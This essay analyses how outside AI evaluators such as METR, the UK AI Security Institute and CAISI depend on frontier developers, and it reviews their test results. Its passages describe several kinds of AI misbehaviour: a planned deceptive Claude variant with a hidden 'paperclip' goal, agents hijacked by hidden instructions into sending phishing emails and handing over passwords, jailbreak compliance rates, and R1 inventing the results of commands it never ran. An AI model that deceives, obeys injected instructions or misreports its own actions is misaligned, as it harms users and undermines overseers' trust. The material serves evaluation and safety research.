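# Three kinds of dependence of outside AI safety bodies on the AI industry

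## The argument that careful people must build, and the outside bodies offered against it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any model has reached. Such models write software, answer questions in most fields of knowledge and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies that train them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are called developers, or labs. Few organisations can afford to join them. Anthropic alone has more than US$500 billion in spending commitments for the coming years, according to *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, a Straits Times news analysis of the prospectus for the company's 2026 share offering.

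The outside bodies train no frontier models but try to shape how the developers handle risk. Four of them come up often. METR, a nonprofit, studies the most advanced AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, tests frontier models, often before public release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, runs evaluations for the American government. Apollo Research, a London start-up, looks for deception in models and for scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to obey. Marta Granados Hernández, a Google public policy fellow writing for the think tank CEPA, describes all four as part of a crowded and uncoordinated field in which she thinks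 the British institute is ahead.

### The argument in premises

Some of the people who fear frontier AI most also build it. Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they said that they left to create a safety-first company from the ground up, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* recounted in 2023. Their choice needs a justification, and the usual one is the "someone must build" argument. It comes in several versions. The version about norms, where a norm is any settled expectation about how developers handle risk, runs like this:

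1. Companies or governments will build frontier AI whether or not careful people take part.
2. Good safety norms, where developers follow them, reduce the harm that frontier AI does.
3. The people who build frontier AI set its safety norms.
4. So careful people should be among those who build it.

The conclusion also needs two assumptions that its defenders seldom state. The first is that careful builders set better norms than whoever would otherwise take their place, and the second is that the good those norms do outweighs the harm of adding another competitor to the race. Some critics reject the argument from the start. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic*, excerpted in The Week's *Anthropic*, denies that any future of AI is inevitable. The dispute over outside bodies, though, is about the claim that builders set the norms.

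*Two Anthropics*, by the commentator Dubach, describes how building frontier AI is supposed to give a lab influence. A lab at the frontier can publish its safety practices, hire the best researchers and speak to lawmakers with some credibility. Rivals see that the practices work and copy them, and the whole industry shifts. People in the field call this a "race to the top".

### Two claims in Anthropic's "Core views"

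Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the main statement of the case for building. It contains a claim about access to research material and one about influence on other people, and readers easily confuse the two.

The claim about research gets most of the space. Anthropic wrote that a major reason for its existence was the need for safety research on frontier systems, which takes an institution that can work with large models and also puts safety first. It argued that the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, in which case nobody could make much progress on them with weaker systems. It also argued that some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge. Researchers must also learn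 how these methods change as models grow, it said. Anthropic expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them could produce compelling evidence of it.

Anthropic argued in a footnote that the researcher has to own the model, which the points above do not establish. It said that access through an API, the interface customers use to send requests to a finished model, is not enough because three kinds of work require developing systems in-house: interpretability (tracing a model's internal computations), fine-tuning (training a finished model further) and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

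One of the company's own projects illustrates the footnote's point. Vox attended a meeting where Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, planned a deliberately deceptive variant of the company's model Claude. The model would have a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a private one, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team would then apply the standard method of training on human preferences and see whether the deception remained. A customer who can only send messages to a finished Claude cannot run that experiment. However, the footnote compares only a customer with an owner and omits the options in between, such as a developer giving outside researchers deeper access or publishing a model's parameters for anyone to alter.

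Much less of the essay is about influencing others. If the safety problem proved hard but soluble, Anthropic hoped to "find and propagate safe ways to train powerful AI systems". If it proved insoluble, the company would gather the evidence and warn the world's institutions so that they could act to prevent the development of dangerous AI. Anthropic also announced plans to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to invite an independent organisation to evaluate its models. These claims are much weaker than the premise that builders set the norms. At most, they imply that a lab with good methods could spread those methods, and the plan includes an outside evaluator from the start.

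Either claim could be true without the other. Even if only a developer can do the crucial research, a regulator could turn the published results into rules, and the careful lab would not need any special influence over its rivals. And even if outsiders can do all the research they like, developers might ignore it until a competitor acts on it.

Anthropic has since restated both claims and made the one about influence more explicit. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models, calls the company's decision to build "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave that ground to developers less focused on safety. It adds that commercial success lets Anthropic do research on frontier models and have a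 greater impact on policy and on "industry norms", a subject the 2023 essay barely touched. The first claim is conditional on powerful AI coming regardless. The second is only that success gives Anthropic more influence on norms than it would otherwise have, which leaves room for others to have some too.

Anthropic uses the same reasoning in its October 2026 prospectus. According to The Straits Times, the company argues there that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. That position makes sense for someone who believes that other companies will keep building.

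### What it takes to set a norm

To "set the norms", somebody has to find out about a risk, write a rule for it, get developers to adopt the rule, and check that they follow it. Different organisations can do each of these tasks, and each task requires different things.

Finding out what frontier models do is mostly a matter of testing them. The UK AI Security Institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and Granados Hernández reports in her CEPA article that all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. Anthropic's claim about research access concerns who can learn what frontier models do, and has little bearing on who may write rules about it.

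The best-known example of a rule written outside the labs is the scaling policy. Under this published rule, a developer measures its model's dangerous capabilities and must have stronger safeguards in place at stated levels before work goes further. METR says that it prototyped the approach. Developers also write rules, and not only for themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework of obligations that it wanted policymakers to place on frontier developers.

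A proposal starts to bind a company when the company adopts it, but the company can later weaken it. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a scaling policy that included a pledge to delay development that might be dangerous. It loosened that pledge in February 2026, and no outside body had a vote on the change. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) reported that the company would no longer delay if it believed it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

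A promise to guard a model's parameters, or to hold back a model that fails a test, is harder to check from a distance because it concerns what employees do out of public view. Talking to the finished model will not reveal whether they kept it. One remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit such evaluators whether or not its rivals do.

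### The critics' answer and the defenders' reply

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reported critics' view that the listing will test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. These complaints are about how one company behaves. The answer to the "someone must build" argument that matters here is more general, and would apply even to a lab that kept all its promises.

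One objection to the argument that careful people must build is that outside bodies set norms without building frontier models. METR trains no frontier models, yet many developers' policies rest on an idea it prototyped. The UK institute trains none either. According to the CEPA article, it has evaluated more than 30 of them, found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and publishes its methods and findings through an open-source platform called Inspect. If organisations like these can find the risks and draft the rules, then the claim that norms come from those who build is false, and a careful person who wants better norms can work somewhere other than a developer.

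How much these examples prove is debatable. METR is describing its own influence when it explains where scaling policies came from, and the adoption of the idea by many companies does not show whose example persuaded them. The praise for the UK institute comes from an opinion article, though the article cites a favourable assessment by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body. Still, nobody disputes that both organisations do this work without training frontier models.

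Defenders of the argument reply that the outside bodies offered as counterexamples depend on the labs and would not exist without them. The UK institute tests models before release under agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it recruited much of its talent from DeepMind and other leading labs. The admiring CEPA article concedes that the institute has no power to impose its decisions on companies or governments. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and these companies gave it access and free tokens, the units by which developers meter the use of their models. Scaling policies bind only the developers that choose to have one.

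In METR's case, at least, the defenders cannot mean financial dependence. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and declines donations from employees of frontier developers. The free tokens are a benefit in kind that METR describes as significant, but the firms it assesses do not fund its payroll, so if it depends on them, it must be for something other than money.

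### What "depend" could mean

Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release. Granados Hernández writes in the CEPA article that the UK institute was the only non-American body with access to it, and that within a week the institute published a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. A defender of the "someone must build" argument will say that the institute depended on Anthropic for this finding. That is true in some sense, but "depended" can mean at least three things here.

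Dependence may mean that the outside bodies would have had nothing to examine without Mythos, as a food inspector would have nothing to inspect without restaurants. This dependence is real, and it would be the same whoever had built the model.

It may mean that Anthropic could have refused. Mythos was not on sale, so the institute could not test it as a customer and needed Anthropic's consent. But any company with a model that was not on sale could have given or withheld consent, whatever its reasons for existing.

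Or the defender may mean that Anthropic's character made the difference, and that a developer less concerned with safety would have kept the institute out if it had reached that level of capability first. The Mythos case alone cannot establish this, because the claim is about something that did not happen.

The phrase "the labs" is equally ambiguous. It can mean whichever companies are at the frontier or only the careful ones, and a speaker can switch between these meanings without noticing. The argument concludes that careful people must build. Showing that an outside body needs somebody to have built a model, or needs some developer's permission to test it, does not yet show that it needs careful people.

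A list of cooperating companies does not settle which meaning fits either. METR's past partners include Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic. A critic will take that as a sign that developers of every kind cooperate with outside assessors. A defender can answer that Meta and Amazon might have refused if a safety-motivated rival had not made outside assessment look normal. The list is compatible with both explanations because it gives no dates or reasons.

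## The three kinds of dependence defined and told apart

Calling an outside body dependent on something means claiming that it could not do certain things without it. We can therefore test for each kind of dependence in the same way, by imagining that the thing is gone, allowing for how everyone else would react, and asking which of the four tasks of norm-setting (finding a risk, writing a rule, getting it adopted and checking it) the body could still do. The dispute depends on answering questions of this sort. For example, METR's list of partners cannot show what Meta and Amazon would have done if there had been no safety-motivated lab, meaning a developer whose stated reason for existing is to make AI development safer.

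### Three tests by removal

The test for dependence on existence is whether a body could do its work if nobody had built a frontier model. An evaluator would have no model to examine and no developer to check. It could still write rules, since a scaling policy can name a level of capability that no model has reached. A body depends on existence alone if, once frontier models have been built, it can do its work with the access that any customer or member of the public has.

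An outside body depends on cooperation for a task if it would be unable to do the task if developers still sold their models but gave outside bodies nothing they were free to withhold. Developers would then provide no early access to unreleased models, no internal records and no interviews with staff, and would make no voluntary promises to follow the body's rules. It does not matter which developer cooperates or why.

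The test for dependence on safety-motivated labs is to imagine the frontier without them but with the other developers still there. The body depended on the safety-motivated labs if the remaining developers would have refused to do what those labs did, but not if they would have done it too, perhaps to please customers or avoid a scandal.

An evaluator's dependence on a developer can differ from task to task. The evaluator may need only a customer's account to find a flaw in a released model, but need the developer's consent to learn whether the company has fixed a similar flaw in a model it uses only internally.

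The instruction to let everyone else react is easy to skip, but following it can change the answer in either direction. If Anthropic disappeared, its researchers would take jobs elsewhere, its customers would buy from rivals, and governments might press the remaining companies harder. Those companies might become more open as a result, or they might give outsiders less access because no careful competitor would make them look bad.

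The date of the removal also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains the usual convention, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis. To judge what would have happened without an event, one keeps the past as it was until about the time of the event and changes only what comes after. If Anthropic disappeared in late 2026, every policy it had published and every imitation by a rival would remain, though they might not exist if nobody had ever founded it. An outside body could therefore have needed a careful lab to start a norm but no longer need one to maintain it.

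The test also applies to cases that involve chance, where Lewis counted one event as depending on another if the first would have been much less likely without the second. A body can depend on a careful lab in this sense even if some other developer might, with luck, have stepped in.

### One evaluator in four imagined worlds

Suppose a nonprofit evaluator has thirty staff and enough donor money to pay for its own computing. It wants to know whether frontier models can help an amateur break into a company's network. It also wants any developer whose model can give such help to make the model refuse to give it to the public and to guard the model's parameters against theft. Any customer can see whether a model refuses, but the guarding takes place inside the company. How much of this the evaluator achieves depends on which developers are at the frontier and what they want.

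| Imagined world | Finding the risk | Writing the rule | Getting it adopted | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer is careless but sells access | After release | Yes | No | Refusals only |
| Careless developers cooperate because customers want it | Before release | Yes | Yes, where customers care | Both parts, where customers care |
| One safety-motivated lab is at the frontier | Before release at that lab | Yes | At that lab, and elsewhere if rivals copy it | Both parts at that lab |
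| That lab is a year behind | Before release, but only for older capabilities | Yes | At that lab, with a weaker pull on rivals | Both parts at that lab |

If every developer is careless but sells access, the evaluator can buy access, test the released models and publish the results. But it learns about each danger only after the public has the model, and it learns nothing about models that a company keeps for its own use. No developer has a reason to adopt the rule. The evaluator can still embarrass companies whose models fail to refuse harmful requests, but it cannot find out how they store their parameters.

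Now suppose that banks and hospitals will not buy a model without the evaluator's report. The developers care no more about safety than before, but they want the sales, so they give the evaluator access before release and adopt its rule. The evaluator can then do all four tasks even with no safety-motivated lab. It still depends on the developers' cooperation, because if they shut it out, it could again test only as a customer.

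Cooperation of this kind extends only as far as the customers' interest. A bank wants to know that a model will not leak its records, but has less reason to pay for a check on harms to strangers. Developers also have good reason to look for a lenient evaluator, and contracts in practice allow for this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that when developers grant access to private information, they usually write a separate contract for each assessor and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

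In a different world, customers are indifferent and every developer is careless except one safety-motivated lab at the frontier. That lab admits the evaluator, adopts both parts of the rule and allows checks on how it guards its parameters, so the evaluator can do everything there. Whether the rule becomes an industry norm depends on the lab's rivals. They may copy the lab because its record makes theirs look poor, or because it has shown that the rule is only a small burden. If they do, the evaluator needed a safety-motivated lab to get its rule adopted, because without that lab it would be back among careless sellers.

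But an observer inside this world could easily mistake it for another in which the banks and hospitals were about to demand reports anyway. Until they did, a careful lab would cooperate in both worlds and its rivals would begin to follow. Without that lab, the evaluator would lose its access in the first world, while in the second it would gain access a little later, at companies that cared only about their customers.

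Finally, suppose the careful lab's best model can do roughly what the leaders' models could do a year ago. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so this lab is at the edge of their definition. The evaluator can still practise examining a model's internals, work out how to inspect a company's security, and show that giving an outsider access does not ruin the business. But it cannot study a danger that first appears in the leaders' newer models, and rivals can say that caution put the lab behind. Any work the evaluator can do equally well here requires a careful lab, but not one at the frontier.

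The three kinds of dependence are nested when a body needs access to a model. If it needs a safety-motivated lab, it also needs cooperation, and if it needs cooperation, it also needs frontier models to exist. But a body that needs an example rather than access can depend on a safety-motivated lab without needing cooperation. Suppose the careful lab admits no outsiders, because it fears for its secrets, but publishes an account of how it guards its parameters and what this costs. A legislature that had believed the industry's claim that such protection was unaffordable now changes its mind and makes the evaluator's rule compulsory. The evaluator received nothing from the lab or any other developer, but it still needed the lab, because no careless company would have published the account.

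The example could also work through customers, who might read the lab's account and ask its rivals for outside tests. The evaluator would then need the rivals to cooperate and the first lab to be present, even though that lab never gave it access. A record of who gave access to whom is therefore not enough to show whether an outside body depends on safety-motivated labs.

### Hard cases

Four arrangements are hard to classify, but the same rule works for all of them. A body depends on the industry's existence for anything it gets on terms open to any customer or member of the public, and on a developer's cooperation for anything it gets on special terms that the developer could have refused. It does not depend on cooperation for anything the law requires the developer to hand over.

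A paid public interface falls under existence. The developer has to be willing to sell, but it sells to everyone, so the evaluator needs no favour from it. This changes if the company closes the evaluator's account while still serving everyone else, or if its terms forbid the tests and it merely tolerates them. The evaluator then depends on the company's cooperation, even if it pays full price. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers who probe models may lose access or face legal threats.

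Donated computing credits fall under cooperation, because the donor could have kept them. One project that Adan and colleagues studied involved both kinds of dependence. Uhura, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) designed by the African research community Masakhane, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic through commercial interfaces that anyone could pay to use, with free credits from OpenAI.

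How much a gift matters depends on whether the recipient could have paid for it. Adan and colleagues say that evaluators control their resources when no provider can withdraw them during the funded period. A philanthropic grant meets this standard, but a provider's credits meet it only in part. METR's free tokens are therefore a form of cooperation. If METR lost them and donors would cover the bill, it would lose money but could still run its tests. If donors could not cover the bill, METR would also lose some of the tests.

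Dependence on published weights (a model's parameters) counts as dependence on existence. A developer chooses whether to publish the weights, but afterwards anyone can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. This applies only to that model. The developer may keep its next one closed, so an evaluator whose methods require weights could need no cooperation this year but have no current models to study next year.

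An evaluator receives the same unreleased model or internal document whether the developer cooperates voluntarily or the law compels access. The two cases differ in how much discretion the developer has. TheorizeIt's *Resource dependency theory* lists discretion over a resource among the factors that give one organisation power over another, along with the resource's importance and the alternatives to it. When a legal duty is in force, the evaluator relies on the state to enforce it. But few duties remove the developer's discretion entirely. If a law demands "adequate access" and lets the developer decide what is adequate, the evaluator needs the developer's cooperation for anything above the minimum.

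### Why help does not prove need

People who defend the "someone must build" argument often point to real help from a lab, such as access to a model or the early adoption of a rule. Even undisputed help may not show that the outside body needed that lab. Philosophers of causation have studied this kind of mistake under the name of preemption.

Lewis began from the idea that a cause makes a difference, in that the effect would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges this idea with an example in which two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, who sees her pull the trigger, holds his fire. Her shot plainly caused the death, but it was not necessary for it, because the other assassin would have killed the dictator if she had not fired.

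An outside evaluator can be in the same position. Suppose that Lab X offers it access to an unreleased model, and that Lab Y would have offered equivalent access but drops the idea when it hears that the evaluator is busy. The evaluator makes an important finding at Lab X. The structural equations that philosophers use for such cases reduce the story to three rules:

- The evaluator works with Lab X if Lab X makes an offer.
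- It works with Lab Y if Lab Y is ready and it is not already working with Lab X.
- It makes the finding if it works with either.

Under the rules, if Lab X had made no offer, the evaluator would have worked with Lab Y and still made the finding, so it did not need Lab X. A different test is used to determine whether Lab X's help caused the finding. Philosophers who use this test keep the backup as it actually was, with the evaluator not working with Lab Y, and then remove Lab X's offer. There is then no finding, so the test correctly identifies Lab X's help as a cause.

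Both answers are right, but they answer different questions. Someone writing the history of the finding should credit Lab X. Someone deciding whether the world needs careful people at Lab X should account for how Lab Y would react to Lab X's absence. The philosopher Robert Northcott denies that preemption is a problem for the view that causing something means making a difference to it. If he is right, there is less reason to separate the two questions in general, but the decision about Lab X still depends on what would happen without it.

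Critics of the "someone must build" argument can misuse preemption too, because they can always imagine a backup. The second assassin counts as a backup only because he was there, armed and ready to shoot. To show that an evaluator did not need a particular lab, a critic needs comparable evidence that another developer was ready, such as a draft contract, similar access already given to someone else, or customers demanding outside tests.

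The backup may also exist only because of the lab it would replace. Perhaps Lab Y was willing to admit evaluators because Lab X had done so for years and made it look normal. Lab Y would then be ready to step in if Lab X had not made this month's offer, but not if Lab X had never existed. Defenders of the argument can make this point about Meta and Amazon.

A lab's help can also affect when something happens without affecting whether it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from Jonathan Bennett in which rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Most people would say the rain caused the delay, but few would say it caused the fire. Similarly, a careful lab might lead developers to adopt a norm two years earlier than they otherwise would have. The outside body then needed the lab to get the norm early. The value of having the norm early depends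 on what the models could do in those two years.

Many disagreements about help come from an unstated comparison. Jonathan Schaffer, another philosopher, holds that a causal claim always contains an implicit "rather than". In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman steals a coconut cake, eats it and has an allergic reaction. She became ill because she stole the cake rather than leaving with nothing, but not because she stole it rather than paying for it. Similarly, "The institute found the danger because Anthropic let it in" is true if the alternative is that Anthropic refused. If the alternative is that another company had built an equally capable model, we can't tell from the institute's actual access whether the sentence is true.

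### How much a body depends

The tests so far are yes-or-no, but dependence also comes in degrees. In the standard account, the sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), one party depends more on another the more it values what the other provides, and less the more easily it could get the same thing elsewhere. A builder who needs capital depends less on one lender if others will lend, but only a little less if they charge far more. Emerson claimed to know only the direction of each effect and left the exact formula to empirical research.

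He then defined the power of A over B as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome, and set this equal to B's dependence on A (Pab = Dba). A company's power therefore varies from one relationship to another. A developer may have great power over an evaluator that needs its unreleased models but hardly any over one that works with published weights.

Power in this sense can exist without anyone using it. It becomes visible only when the stronger party demands something the weaker one would rather refuse. The absence of quarrels between an evaluator and a developer is therefore poor evidence of low dependence. The evaluator may be free of pressure, or it may have so much to lose that it avoids subjects that would start a quarrel.

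The dependence can also be mutual. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) gives the example of General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors could not easily get enough car bodies elsewhere, and Fisher had no other buyer of comparable size. If customers insist on a particular evaluator's report, a developer needs that evaluator much as Fisher needed General Motors.

A resource's cost is a poor guide to how much it matters. *The External Control of Organizations*, a 1978 book by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, developed Emerson's ideas into a theory of organisations. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Nienhüser, 2008) explains that they called a resource critical if an organisation could not keep functioning without it, however small its share of the budget. This definition is close to the removal tests above. For example, two weeks with an unreleased model may be the one thing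 an evaluator cannot replace, even if it costs the developer almost nothing, while a grant may easily replace free tokens worth a lot of money.

Outside bodies can differ widely in how much they depend on AI developers, as a dispute on the forum LessWrong shows. Under Buck's notes on kinds of third-party risk assessment, a commenter compared AI assessors with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that, in the commenter's telling, kept quiet about fraud at Enron because it could not afford to lose the client. A member of Redwood, an organisation that has reviewed training practices at OpenAI, replied that Redwood was mostly not in this position, and that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". This is Redwood's own assessment, and nobody has tested it by cutting Redwood off, but Redwood is judging its dependence in the right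 way, by considering what it would have left without those relationships.

Emerson listed four ways in which an unequal relationship can become more equal, and each applies to evaluators and developers. The evaluator can reduce its desire for private access by choosing questions it can answer with public models. It can find other developers to work with. The developer can come to value the evaluator more, for example because customers trust its reports. Or evaluators can join together and deny the developer an alternative. Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms of engagement, which would have this last effect by preventing a company from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

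Emerson distinguished these changes from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party adjusts its values so that the other's demands hurt less. An evaluator that gradually persuades itself that a developer's requested redactions do no harm will find the relationship easier but remain just as dependent.

The kind of dependence can also affect its degree by limiting the number of alternatives. If an evaluator could get what it needs from any of six developers, it depends on cooperation, but no single developer has much power over it. If only a safety-motivated lab would provide the same thing, and there is just one at the frontier, the evaluator has no other supplier. By Emerson's reasoning, the evaluator would then find it hardest to resist the lab whose good intentions it relies on.

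### Dependence and independence

In writing about evaluation, "independence" usually refers to whether evaluators can use their own judgement and report what they find, rather than to the absence of dependence, as in everyday speech. An evaluator can need a developer's model and still publish a damning report on it, or need no developer and still have little say over its own work.

The most detailed attempt to separate the two is a framework that Adan and colleagues published in November 2026. They call it PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence:

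- **Power** has two parts. Design authority means deciding what to test, how to score it and how to interpret the results. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing, data, funding and access to models that a test requires.
- **Access** covers the terms on which evaluators can use those resources, including who qualifies, for how long, and with what limits on publication.
- **Adequacy** is whether the resources are good enough for the purpose, and whether the test fits the setting it is supposed to describe.
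- **Independence** is whether evaluators can choose what to test, publish freely and continue over time without anyone else's approval.

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Independence was never more than partial when Africans designed the work but outsiders controlled the infrastructure, as with Uhura. Two projects reached a high level of independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda paid for its computing with a foundation grant, and a South African team used university hardware and rented cloud services with no outside funding.

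The result is weaker than it sounds because the definition of independence already includes the ability to run and repeat tests, so people who do not control the means of running them can hardly score high. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link is partly built into their definitions. With twelve projects, two of which ran no models, they describe it as a documented pattern and make no statistical claim. The result does show that outsiders who write the questions are still vulnerable if someone else decides whether they may ask them again.

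An outside body may also rely on someone other than a developer. The study also covers three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, which Singapore and the United Kingdom led, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran any models. The exercise's lead ran Kenya's tasks, so Kenya relied on fellow evaluators for that step. The documents do not show whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone, or whether it chose its role. There is also no record that Canada ran models in any of the three exercises, which suggests that national wealth does not fully explain which institutes ran them.

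The imagined evaluator has the opposite problem when it buys access from careless developers. It picks its own targets, pays for its own work and publishes what it likes, so it is highly independent in those respects, but its access is inadequate for questions that only insiders can answer. When customers push developers to give it more access, its access improves, but it then relies on companies that may later change their minds.

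PAAI cannot by itself identify dependence on safety-motivated labs. It covers who controls a resource and on what terms they share it, but not why they share it or who would replace them if they stopped. Free credits from a careful lab and from a careless one would count the same if both labs could withdraw them. Telling the two cases apart takes evidence about how developers behave when no safety-motivated lab is there to set an example.

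## Outside work that needs only that frontier models exist

METR keeps a public list of its evaluation reports and notes for each one whether the developer took part. METR describes 12 of the 15 entries as partnerships, and all 12 concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It marks the other three, published between February and June 2025, "No company involvement". One covers DeepSeek-V3, one covers DeepSeek-R1, and one covers a set of DeepSeek and Qwen models. DeepSeek and Qwen are Chinese model families with openly published weights.

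Three reports out of fifteen is a poor measure of what METR could do alone, because METR has little reason to work without access when OpenAI or Anthropic offers it. Had both companies refused, METR could still have bought ordinary access to their released models and written later, thinner reports. METR says it occasionally evaluates released models without the developer. The quality of the work done without a developer's help matters more than its share of the reports.

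### METR's test of DeepSeek-R1

METR tested whether DeepSeek's R1 could do dangerous things by itself, such as carry out cyberattacks, speed up AI research or copy itself to new machines. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) states that METR had no affiliation with DeepSeek and used a copy hosted by a third party.

METR assembled 76 automatically scored tasks and hired human experts to attempt them. The experts' times ranged from 5 minutes to 8 hours, and METR estimated the times for 18 tasks outside their skills. It then wrapped R1 in a program that let it act as an agent. In each round, R1 wrote a plan and six possible commands, then scored each command twice. The program ran the command with the best average score. METR repeated almost every task at least five times, with a limit of 8 million tokens and 10 hours per run.

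METR fitted a curve to the successes and failures to estimate a model's chance of completing a task, given how long the task takes a human. R1's chance fell to 50% at tasks that took experts about 35 minutes. That was barely better than DeepSeek-V3's 33 minutes and slightly better than the result for o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September 2024. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better. On a separate set of six AI research problems, R1 performed like a human expert at the 28th percentile when both had 16 hours. METR concluded that R1 did not bring a new level of dangerous capability.

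Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one, and METR acknowledged this. Less than a week of adjusting the agent program had noticeably improved R1's scores on practice tasks, so more work might have improved them further. A partnership with the developer might have helped with this, since a developer knows how to get the best performance from its own model. METR also did not check whether R1 was hiding what it could do, and it had to discard about 3% of runs because the third-party host's unstable service made them time out.

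However, METR could read R1's reasoning in full, which it often cannot do with closed models. It found R1 second-guessing itself at length, switching between languages, and sometimes inventing the results of commands it had never run.

### An American agency and Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since tested a series of Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and the Commerce Department calls them "adversary AI", so CAISI has little reason to expect goodwill from their developers.

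CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the method most clearly. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers, so it didn't need to use an interface run by Z.ai or anyone else. It checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two tests. The report is dated 8 July, 22 days after the release.

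CAISI combines many tests into one scale using a technique from school examinations, in which the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If capability and difficulty are equal, the chance is one half. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results at once, and then looks for the earlier American model whose capability comes closest to that of the Chinese one.

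CAISI can therefore check a developer's claims about its own model. DeepSeek's figures for V4 Pro suggested that it matched American models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as good. The results differed partly because CAISI used unpublished tests, which developers cannot train their models on. In one of these tests, a model rewrites a program in another language. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on the program-rewriting test CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6.

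CAISI also finds safety problems. In September 2025 it reported on three DeepSeek models and four American ones. It tested them for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as those built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over passwords. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, which words a request so that a model answers what it should refuse. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

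GLM-5.2 did better in some respects. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks and none succeeded. The model refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks on a web browser's code. It also answered more of the sensitive questions about biology than the American models did. Part of that last difference arises because CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters and the Chinese ones without any, as someone who downloaded them would run them.

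These results call for caution because CAISI may be glad to find that Chinese models are worse. NIST describes it as the American industry's main point of contact in government, and announced the 2025 evaluation with a statement from the commerce secretary that American AI dominates. But CAISI says that it chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it reported that the model was cheaper to use than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. Because the weights are open, anyone in any country can also download the same model and repeat the public tests, which outsiders can't do when an evaluator has private access to an unreleased model.

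Some of CAISI's work belongs in a different category, though. CAISI needed nobody's help to learn that GLM-5.2 assists with attacks, but it needed special access from American companies to measure accurately how far the model was behind theirs. Its capability tests compared GLM-5.2 with versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that ordinary customers cannot get, with their developers' outer safeguards switched off. With the public versions, refusals would have lowered the American models' scores and made GLM-5.2 look closer to the frontier than it was.

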